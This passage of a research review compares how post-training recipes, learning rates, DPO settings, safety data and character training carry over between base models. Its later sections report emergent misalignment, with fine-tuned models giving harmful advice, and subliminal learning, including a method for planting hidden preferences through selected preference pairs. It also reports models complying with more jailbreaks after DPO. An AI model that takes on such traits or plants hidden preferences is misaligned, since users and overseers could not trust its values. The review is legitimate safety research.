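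The gains did not extend to longer completions when outputs were cut to the length of the correct answer. On two tests of filling in whole blocks of code, all three original models then beat their trained versions by 3 to 12 points. Erfanian and colleagues write that the trained models still win on every test under this rule, but their own figures contradict this. The rule gives the original models help that a real user could not, since the user would not know the correct answer's length. Without the cut, training raised the scores on both block tests in all three families.

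The effect depended heavily on the amount of data. Qwen's Delulu score fell from 42.9 to 18.7 with 5,000 examples and was still only 26.9 with 20,000, but it reached 61.7 with 50,000. A team that tried a small sample first would have concluded that the data were harmful, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from 1,000-example experiments.

### Do narrow skills carry over better than broad ones?

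A format is the same for every model, and once a model has learned it there is little left to gain, so weak models can catch up, as CodeLlama did. Mathematical reasoning depends more on what the base model can already do, which is probably why the first Tülu mixture widened the gap between weak and strong base models on GSM8K. Training on long reasoning solutions worked less well than training on short ones for small student models, but better for larger ones.

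However, this comparison favours the code-completion data, because its three base models were all code models of the same size that had learned to fill gaps during pretraining. The four models trained on the Tülu mixture differed far more from one another. No study has trained the same varied group of base models on large sets of both kinds of data.

A model's size can also change the side effects of training on narrow data. The code-completion data raised the Delulu score of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B by 12.8 points but lowered its score on multi-line Python gaps from 27.1 to 11.0. The 7B version's score on those gaps rose from 16.1 to 22.9. Erfanian and colleagues suggest that the smaller model learned to keep every completion short because nearly all the training examples were short. FLAN may have had a similar effect in the experiments by Harada and colleagues, where its short answers lowered most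 scores. An unwanted narrow habit can thus carry over easily, and tests of the target skill alone may miss it.

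## Do learning rates and the DPO strength setting transfer?

The largest comparison of training data used settings tuned on a single base model, and those settings may not have suited the others. The DPO settings teams tune most are the learning rate and the strength setting, β. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a team loses by copying both settings from another model or dataset.

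### DPO runs on eight base models

The experiments used five sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models. Each base model went through SFT on Olmo 3's Dolci Instruct data, then one pass of DPO over about 259,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. All eight models were tested with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β, the DPO strength setting (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04). Each Qwen3 model was also tested with one to nine more combinations.

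Four of the eleven tests were chat tests: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Two judge models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, scored the chat responses separately. The chat results below are from the Qwen judge. The other seven tests, which include GSM8K, GPQA and IFEval, need no judge.

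For Qwen3 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's whole gain over the SFT checkpoint, which was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint.

The table shows the best learning rate and β for each model.

| Model | Chat tests | Tests without a judge | All eleven tests |
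|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
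| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 |

On all eleven tests together, Qwen3's best learning rate doubled from 0.6B to 1.7B, then fell by a factor of 20 by 14B. OLMo 2, by contrast, needed its highest DPO learning rate at its largest size. At 8B, the best learning rate was also lower on the chat tests than on the other tests, by a factor of ten for Qwen3 and four for Llama.

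Many of these values are at the edge of the range the team tried. A β of 0.01 was the lowest in every grid, so the best value may be lower. The grids also left out Zephyr's β of 0.1.

### Copying settings between model sizes

Transfer regret measures how much a team loses by using settings chosen elsewhere. To calculate it, Mahadik and colleagues first put the tests on a common scale. For each test, they subtracted the mean score across the settings and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged the results to get one number, Z, for each setting:

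regret = (Z of best − Z of copied) / (Z of best − Z of worst)

Suppose the best of the nine settings has a Z of 1.1, the worst −1.4 and the copied one 0.1. The regret is (1.1 − 0.1)/(1.1 + 1.4) = 0.4, so the copied setting falls short of the best by 40% of the gap between best and worst. Regret does not measure the size of that gap. If all nine settings scored about the same, even a setting with a regret of 1 would score only slightly below the best.

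The table gives regrets for Qwen3 on all eleven tests, using the nine shared settings.

| Settings chosen on | Used on | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 0.997 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 0.287 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.222 |
| 8B | 4B | 0.028 |
| 4B | 14B | 0.784 |
| 14B | 4B | 0.251 |

The size difference between two models is a poor predictor of how much performance drops when settings are copied from one to the other. Copying from 1.7B to 4B gave almost the worst result available, while copying from 0.6B to 8B, a much bigger jump, caused a far smaller drop. Direction also matters, since settings chosen at 8B worked well at 4B, but those chosen at 4B worked less well at 8B.

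The drop at 4B is surprisingly abrupt. The best setting there was a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01, and the setting copied from 1.7B differs only in having twice the learning rate. The copied setting combines the highest shared learning rate with the lowest β, so it probably moves the model furthest from its SFT checkpoint. That may be far enough for DPO to start damaging the 4B model. But Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance could have exaggerated the drop.

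There is another reason for some caution about individual regrets. The team lists the same best shared setting for 8B and 14B, so copying it from either model to 4B should give the same regret, but the published figures are 0.028 and 0.251.

On the chat tests, the nine settings ranked similarly on the 0.6B and 1.7B models (rank correlation 0.70) and across the three larger models (pairwise correlations of 0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative (−0.72 to −0.13), so settings that did well on the small models tended to do badly on the larger ones.

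When the team used all eleven tests, the split between small and large models remained, but most of the agreement among the larger models disappeared. For example, the correlation between the 8B and 14B models was −0.02.

With only nine settings, two unrelated rankings will correlate beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty. Many of the individual correlations could therefore be due to chance, although the consistent split is harder to explain that way. The chat ranking at 0.6B is particularly doubtful because the two judges' rankings correlated at −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 at every larger size. A team that tunes its settings on a very small model may be choosing settings that suit the judge more than the model.

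### Copying across families and datasets

Settings did not consistently carry over between families, even when the models were similar in size. On all eleven tests, the rankings of settings for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was −0.67 for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 for the two 8B models. Three pairs are too few to show how often settings fail to carry over, and two of the pairs differ somewhat in size. Still, a team that used Qwen3 4B's ranking to choose settings for Llama 3.2 3B would have done worse than if it had ignored the ranking.

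Other teams have not assumed that one set of values works for every model. Meng and colleagues, for example, tuned SimPO's settings separately for each of their starting models.

Changing the preference data had an even larger effect on the bigger models. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine runs at each Qwen3 size with UltraFeedback in place of the Olmo 3 pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table shows the best shared settings and the regret in each direction, again on all eleven tests.

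| Qwen3 size | Best with Olmo 3 pairs | Best with UltraFeedback | Regret, Olmo 3 to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

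For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting for each of the two datasets was the worst for the other, so a team that switches datasets can lose everything it gained from tuning, even if it keeps the same base model.

The number of pairs may be part of the reason, along with their content. UltraFeedback has fewer than a quarter as many pairs, so a run had 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a higher learning rate may partly make up for the shorter training. Training on an equal number of pairs from each dataset would separate the two effects.

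### Validation loss as a guide

Testing every candidate on eleven benchmarks takes a lot of compute, so a team might prefer to pick the setting with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. On Qwen3, this gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 on all eleven benchmarks, where 0 is the best setting and 1 is the worst. Picking at random would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly over that range. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat tests.

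Part of the problem is that β appears in the DPO loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. Mahadik and colleagues therefore ranked the learning rates within each value of β, but the rankings' agreement with test scores still varied from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B.

Chat tests agreed with one another more closely than the other tests did on how to rank the settings. At each Qwen3 size, the average correlation between chat tests' rankings was between 0.47 and 0.84, while the average for the other tests never exceeded 0.27. Agreement among chat tests does not prove that they measure quality, and they do not always agree. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval's ranking conflicted with those of the other three chat tests, which agreed closely with one another.

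### A learning rate for SFT that does carry over

The evidence for SFT is more encouraging. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, planned 1,008 runs on six Qwen3 and three Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All three work at Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models for customers, and they used data from four customer tasks. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, the method that trains a small set of added weights, and fitted this rule to each family:

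best learning rate = constant × (2000 / width)ᵖ

Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and p measures how quickly the best learning rate falls as models get wider. With LoRA, p was indistinguishable from zero in both families, so the best rate was about 10⁻³ at every size. Compared with separate tuning, using that one value everywhere raised validation loss by less than 0.01, which typically changed each token's probability by no more than about 1%. The same rate was the best one tried in 13 of 16 cases on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the team had kept out of the fit.

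For full fine-tuning, the best learning rate was about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the evidence that it stays the same as width changes is weaker. The estimate of p for Qwen3 was 0.27, with a range from 0 to 0.75. If p is 0.75, doubling the width would lower the best learning rate by about 40%.

These results conflict with the DPO results less than they seem to. O'Neill and colleagues tried learning rates about a factor of three apart, so they could easily have missed the twofold differences that mattered at 4B. They also judged settings by validation loss, which appears to work better in SFT than in DPO. Within a single model, dataset and training method, lower loss went with higher judged quality, with absolute correlations between 0.38 and 0.88.

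Mahadik and colleagues ran a smaller SFT search on Qwen3 and likewise found that no moderate learning rate was consistently best. Only the highest, 5 × 10⁻⁴, was clearly bad at every size. SFT may tolerate a wider range of learning rates than DPO.

Even so, a rate that suits many base models may not suit every recipe. The rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is six times what Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the same base model as the largest Llama in this study. The two recipes used different data, batch sizes and forms of the loss.

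### Why base models might need different settings

One possible reason is how long the developer pretrained the model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 1B (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025). The base model kept improving, but the fine-tuned versions got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning on the Anthropic-HH dialogues, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC, a science test, than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. They call this **catastrophic overtraining**. They did not see it in a 7B OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

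They found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, even random noise. An approximation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could affect the choice of learning rate:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · d² · κ

Here d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the sharpness, meaning how steeply the pretraining loss curves upwards in that direction. A base model that is twice as sharp forgets twice as much from the same update. To keep forgetting at the original level, fine-tuning has to move the weights about 29% less, which usually means a lower learning rate.

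The outcome depends on how quickly the best learning rate for the new task falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the lower rate protects the model's general ability and longer pretraining still helps. If it falls slowly, the model learns the task but loses general ability. If it does not fall at all, task performance and general ability both get worse.

This could explain why OLMo 2 7B needed higher learning rates than Llama 3.1 8B, since Ai2 trained OLMo on about 4 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. It does not explain the trend in Qwen3. If Alibaba trained all five sizes on similar amounts of text, the smallest would be the most overtrained and should need the lowest learning rate, but it did best with one of the higher rates.

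Later work disputes whether the number of tokens is the real cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate decay towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed flat until the decay began, then rose steeply, and fine-tuning caused more forgetting from then on.

The timing suggests that learning-rate decay is a cause, but a direct test did not confirm this. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without decay, and sharpness changed in much the same way in both runs. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training data interfered. Springer and colleagues' smaller experiments also suggest that decay is not the whole cause, because they lowered the learning rate to zero in every model and the models with more pretraining were still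 more sensitive.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence that decay matters. The team pretrained 1B and 8B models with several schedules, then ran SFT on a version of the Tülu 3 data, tuning the SFT learning rate for each model. The 1B and 8B models without decay scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models with decay before SFT, but 0.3 and 1.1 points above them afterward. The 1B lead is small enough to be noise, but the same reversal appeared in further experiments with mid-training and with 2 trillion tokens.

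Watts and colleagues deliberately reduced sharpness by training OLMo 2 1B for a final 50 billion tokens with a method that favours flatter solutions. The model then forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. In smaller models, the benefit was lowest for the Tülu 3 data, possibly because those data resemble ordinary pretraining text.

The damage from overtraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reduced it by starting to fine-tune OLMo 1B on its pretraining objective and gradually shifting the weight to the instruction data. But this method needs text similar to the pretraining data, and most developers do not release their pretraining data.

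Long pretraining can still be worthwhile. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, the best overtrained checkpoints still beat those trained on the conventional amount of text. The ideal amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than for base models without fine-tuning.

These studies all used forms of supervised training, so applying their results to DPO is a guess. They do suggest that a team could measure sharpness before choosing settings. Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding slight random noise to the weights and checking how much the model's predictions changed, which anyone with the weights can do. Whether that estimate predicts the best learning rate remains to be tested.

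### Stopping bad runs early

Retuning takes less compute if a team can recognise poor settings before the runs finish. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through DPO with the final ranking. On all eleven tests, the correlations for Qwen3 were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, the setting that led at this point was also the best at the end, whereas the one copied from the 1.7B model was almost the worst.

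On Llama, the setting that led after 20% of the run finished best at 3B and 8B and had a regret of 0.145 at 1B. Stopping at a fixed point can still go wrong. In the UltraFeedback runs on Qwen3 1.7B, the correlation on chat tests was 0.08 after about 20% of training and rose to 0.72 by about 30%.

A full DPO run on Qwen3 14B took about 165 GPU-hours, so trying nine settings would take almost 1,500. Stopping all nine at 30% and finishing only the best one would take about 560, plus testing. The learning rate in these experiments followed a schedule set for the full run, so a team copying this approach should start full-length runs and stop them early rather than schedule shorter ones.

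Search algorithms that choose each setting based on earlier results can save more, but only with enough runs to learn from. Mahadik and colleagues simulated five search methods by interpolating between their measured results. With time for about 16 full runs, one method, CQR, reliably beat random search, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on the chat tests. None of the five reliably beat it when there was time for only two runs.

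### Letting agents search for the recipe

Some researchers now give the whole search to AI agents. PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, target tests and a time limit, and leaves it to find the data and run the training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, used the same tests but gave the search more structure:

1. A language model lists options for the data sources, data processing, mixture and training settings.
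2. It combines these options into several candidate recipes, drawing on the results of earlier trials.
3. A statistical model predicts how each candidate will score in each subject and picks the most promising one.
4. The software trains and tests a model with that recipe, then adds the result to the record.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the method raised Qwen3 1.7B to an average of 41.1 on six tests of mathematics, coding and science, compared with 15.4 for the strongest rival method. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, it raised Qwen3 4B to 53.8, compared with 40.8 for the strongest rival. The rivals included PostTrainBench's agent.

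These are large gains over other automated methods, but the search uses scores on the target tests to choose both its recipes and the final checkpoint. This risks the kind of overfitting that Tülu 3's unseen tests revealed. Each search also produces a recipe for one base model, so the scores do not show whether the recipe would work on another. That may matter less if searches come to need little enough compute that a team could run a new one for every base model it adopts.

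## Do safety and character training carry over?

The comparisons so far are mostly about what a model can do. A recipe also affects which requests the model refuses and how it answers. There is less evidence on these effects, and some of it is about traits nobody meant to train.

### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

Open recipes teach refusal with SFT examples in which the prompt asks for something harmful and the response declines. A model trained only on these refusal examples could learn to refuse anything that contains an alarming word, so recipes also include harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with ordinary answers. In an invented pair, "How do I blow up my neighbour's shed?" gets a refusal and "How do I blow up a photo to poster size?" gets instructions.

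Tülu 3's 111,000 safety prompts come from three datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 each, including many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering a harmful request. CoCoNot supplies the other 10,983, including some that a model should not simply comply with for reasons other than safety, such as requests that leave out necessary information or treat the model as a person. Lambert and colleagues found that contrastive prompts such as CoCoNot's helped prevent over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests.

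Tülu 3 describes its safety data as largely "orthogonal" to the rest of the mixture. Removing the safety data lowered the 8B SFT model's safety score by 18 points, but the average of the other eleven tests fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. Removing the WildChat, persona or mathematics data raised the safety score by between 0.4 and 2.1 points. A team can therefore probably change the rest of the mixture without rebalancing the safety data, although these experiments used only one base model.

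Even when trained without any safety data, the model scored about the same on safety as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2). The other datasets must have taught it to refuse often, perhaps because they contained refusals written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### What the safety average counts

The safety score is an average of six tests. The table shows Tülu 3's results after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

| Test | Prompts | 8B | 70B |
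|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | Direct and adversarial requests | 99.2 → 98.9 → 98.5 | 99.1 → 99.2 → 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 jailbreak methods | 95.8 → 87.0 → 85.5 | 95.3 → 87.0 → 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests in jailbreak templates | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 |
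| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless adversarial prompts | 86.7 → 81.1 → 78.8 | 88.6 → 86.3 → 86.2 |
| XSTest | 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes | 90.4 → 92.4 → 93.3 | 91.1 → 94.9 → 92.4 |
| Average | | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |

A classifier called WildGuard labels each response as a refusal or as compliance. Refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one both count as correct, so a drop in the average means the model complied with more harmful requests, refused more harmless ones, or both.

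Tülu 3's safety scores fell mainly because the models complied with more jailbreaks. The Do-Anything-Now test, which contains only harmful requests, accounts for more than half of the fall at 8B and about 70% at 70B. Both models still refused nearly all of HarmBench's requests, and their XSTest scores ended higher than after SFT. The classifier does not measure how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, so the extra harm could be smaller than the scores suggest.

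The average gives little weight to over-refusal. If every prompt counts equally within its test, harmless prompts account for about 11% of the average, so a model that refused everything would score about 89, slightly more than either finished Tülu 3 model.

The scores may also overstate how well the recipe works. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as two of the training datasets, and Tülu 3 has no unseen safety test that could reveal overfitting. A high average can also hide weak results on individual tests. At 70B, Tülu 3 beat Meta's Instruct model by almost 12 points on average but scored lower on Do-Anything-Now, with 67.7 against 80.0.

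### Safety scores on seven base models

The OLMo 2 team used the same six-test average. The table combines the scores from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* with those for Tülu 3.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 | −5.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 | −1.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 | −7.9 |
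| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −7.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −6.1 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −1.0 |

The SFT stage carried over very well. After this stage, six of the seven models scored between 93.1 and 94.6, although they ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters and came from two families. Few other results in these recipes are so uniform. The 405B model scored outside that range, and the reason is unclear.

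The later stages mostly lowered the score, by amounts that varied widely between base models. DPO lowered it on every model, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. RLVR lowered it on six of the seven, by up to 6.0 points, and raised it slightly on the 405B model.

The averages alone can't show what changed in OLMo 2. But the model would have had to start refusing about 70% of the harmless prompts for over-refusal to explain the whole fall at 32B, under the same assumption about how those prompts count toward the average. Greater compliance with harmful requests is a much more likely explanation.

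Neither preference tuning nor RLVR directly rewards safety. In both recipes, the judge did not rate the preference pairs for safety, so a detailed answer to a harmful request could score higher than a refusal. RLVR rewards only correct answers and satisfied constraints. The two largest drops in safety during RLVR were in OLMo 2 1B and 32B, which used GRPO, while the other five models used PPO. Those two also had a slightly different SFT mixture, so GRPO is only a possible cause.

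The effect of training on safety can also depend on the base model. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO on prompts about violence made Olmo 3 much less safe but left Llama 3.1 almost fully safe. A team should therefore measure safety after every stage on its own base model. Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid without a safety comparison, so the closest test of the recipe on a new architecture provides no evidence about refusals.

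### One character method on three families

Character training shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values, such as how warm or blunt it is. Companies do this routinely but disclose little about it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method in *Open Character Training* and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They started from the developers' post-trained versions, so the results test the method across model families but not on base models.

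They trained eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, as follows:

1. Write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. Have a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answer prompts while following the constitution. These are the chosen responses. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution, which gives the rejected responses.
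3. Train the student on these pairs with DPO.
4. Have the new model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself.
5. Run SFT on these texts.

One response in every preference pair and all of the later SFT data come from the student's own model family, so the data change with the model even though the procedure and published settings stay the same.

To measure character, Maiya and colleagues asked each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. A judge then guessed the trait from the model's response. About 25,000 such choices gave Elo ratings for roughly 150 traits. Before training, Qwen tended to choose methodical and formal traits, Llama more colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable and anxious ones. The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

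This is strong convergence, but GLM-4.5-Air was both the teacher for all three models and the judge, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's particular version of each trait.

The other tests showed clearer differences between families. In one, the original model answered a question, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A classifier then guessed the persona from the second answer, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) indicates how well the trained model kept to its persona after the original model's answer. The table also compares coherence with two methods that need less compute: putting the constitution in a system prompt, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations.

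| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Wins on coherence against a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Wins on coherence against steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| MMLU, original → malicious persona | 67.4 → 53.9 | 74.1 → 73.5 | 60.6 → 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA, original → loving persona | 45.9 → 45.4 | 54.7 → 47.4 | 43.9 → 46.6 |

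The SFT stage helped every model, although Qwen still fell out of character most often. On Gemma, a system prompt produced answers almost as coherent as training did. Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced general ability, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points with both of the well-meaning personas they tested. So the side effects of character training seem to carry over less reliably than the character itself.

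### Misalignment from narrow bad data

Fine-tuning can also give a model a bad character by accident. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**.

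The effect is not specific to GPT-4o or to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips caused it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind, was enough. (An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix.)

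Most studies measure emergent misalignment with about fifty questions or fewer and a single score. Domingues and colleagues instead tested eight open-weight models on 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned each model on thirteen datasets and left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the bad answers caused the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself.

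Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a team that checks a new base model with only one overall score could miss a change in a particular behaviour.

The results are less useful for ranking models by vulnerability, because every model was trained at the same learning rate and only once per dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models usually grew as the training loss fell. A model that seems resistant may therefore have learned less from the bad data at that learning rate. On one model and dataset, changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a run that learned the bad advice as well but stayed much better aligned elsewhere.

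Zhang and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained base models. On the two larger question sets, questions that a fine-tuned model answered worse tended to be ones its base model also answered worse, with an average correlation of about 0.30. Pretraining therefore seems to have a modest influence on which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

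Unlike the data that cause emergent misalignment, the training data in **subliminal learning** look harmless to a reader. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on those numbers often showed a preference for owls too.

Cloud and colleagues saw this only when teacher and student shared a base model. They explain it with a mathematical argument that, when both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Maiya and colleagues cite this work as part of the reason for having each model write its own character data.

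Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, vanished with full fine-tuning, and depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

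In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern across ranks to poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning could also pass on a preference, but it needed far more data. Models trained with LoRA to save memory may therefore pick up more hidden traits than fully fine-tuned models.

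Preference pairs can carry traits as well. In one method, a model scores each pair in an existing dataset by how much a system prompt s, such as "You love owls", shifts it towards the chosen response:

w = [ log π(chosen | x, s) − log π(rejected | x, s) ] − [ log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x) ]

If the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 5 with the system prompt and by 2 without it, w is 3. Training with DPO on the pairs with the highest w can pass on the preference without anyone writing new responses. Feng and colleagues found that a larger β strengthened this effect and a small one removed it, which is surprising because a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. Penalties for moving away from the reference have been proposed as a defence against emergent misalignment, so a setting that limits emergent misalignment could make this transfer of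 preferences worse.

### When teacher and student have different bases

The requirement for a shared base proved too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small base models on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column of the table gives the median rise in that probability among those students.

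| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

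Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred across every boundary they tested, but usually much more weakly than within one model. The strongest Pythia results across models often came from long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen for three animals. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Number lists from another family's model therefore transmit hidden traits poorly.

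A teacher's preferences may pass to students more easily through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe work in which teachers answered everyday instructions, and students from other families picked up their preferences even after an LLM judge had removed every answer that seemed to hint at them. Later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which would explain why a shared base was unnecessary. Most SFT data are text of this kind, so choosing a teacher from another family does not guarantee that the student won't pick up its preferences. A teacher from the same family often gives better training data, but it also makes purely hidden transfer more likely.

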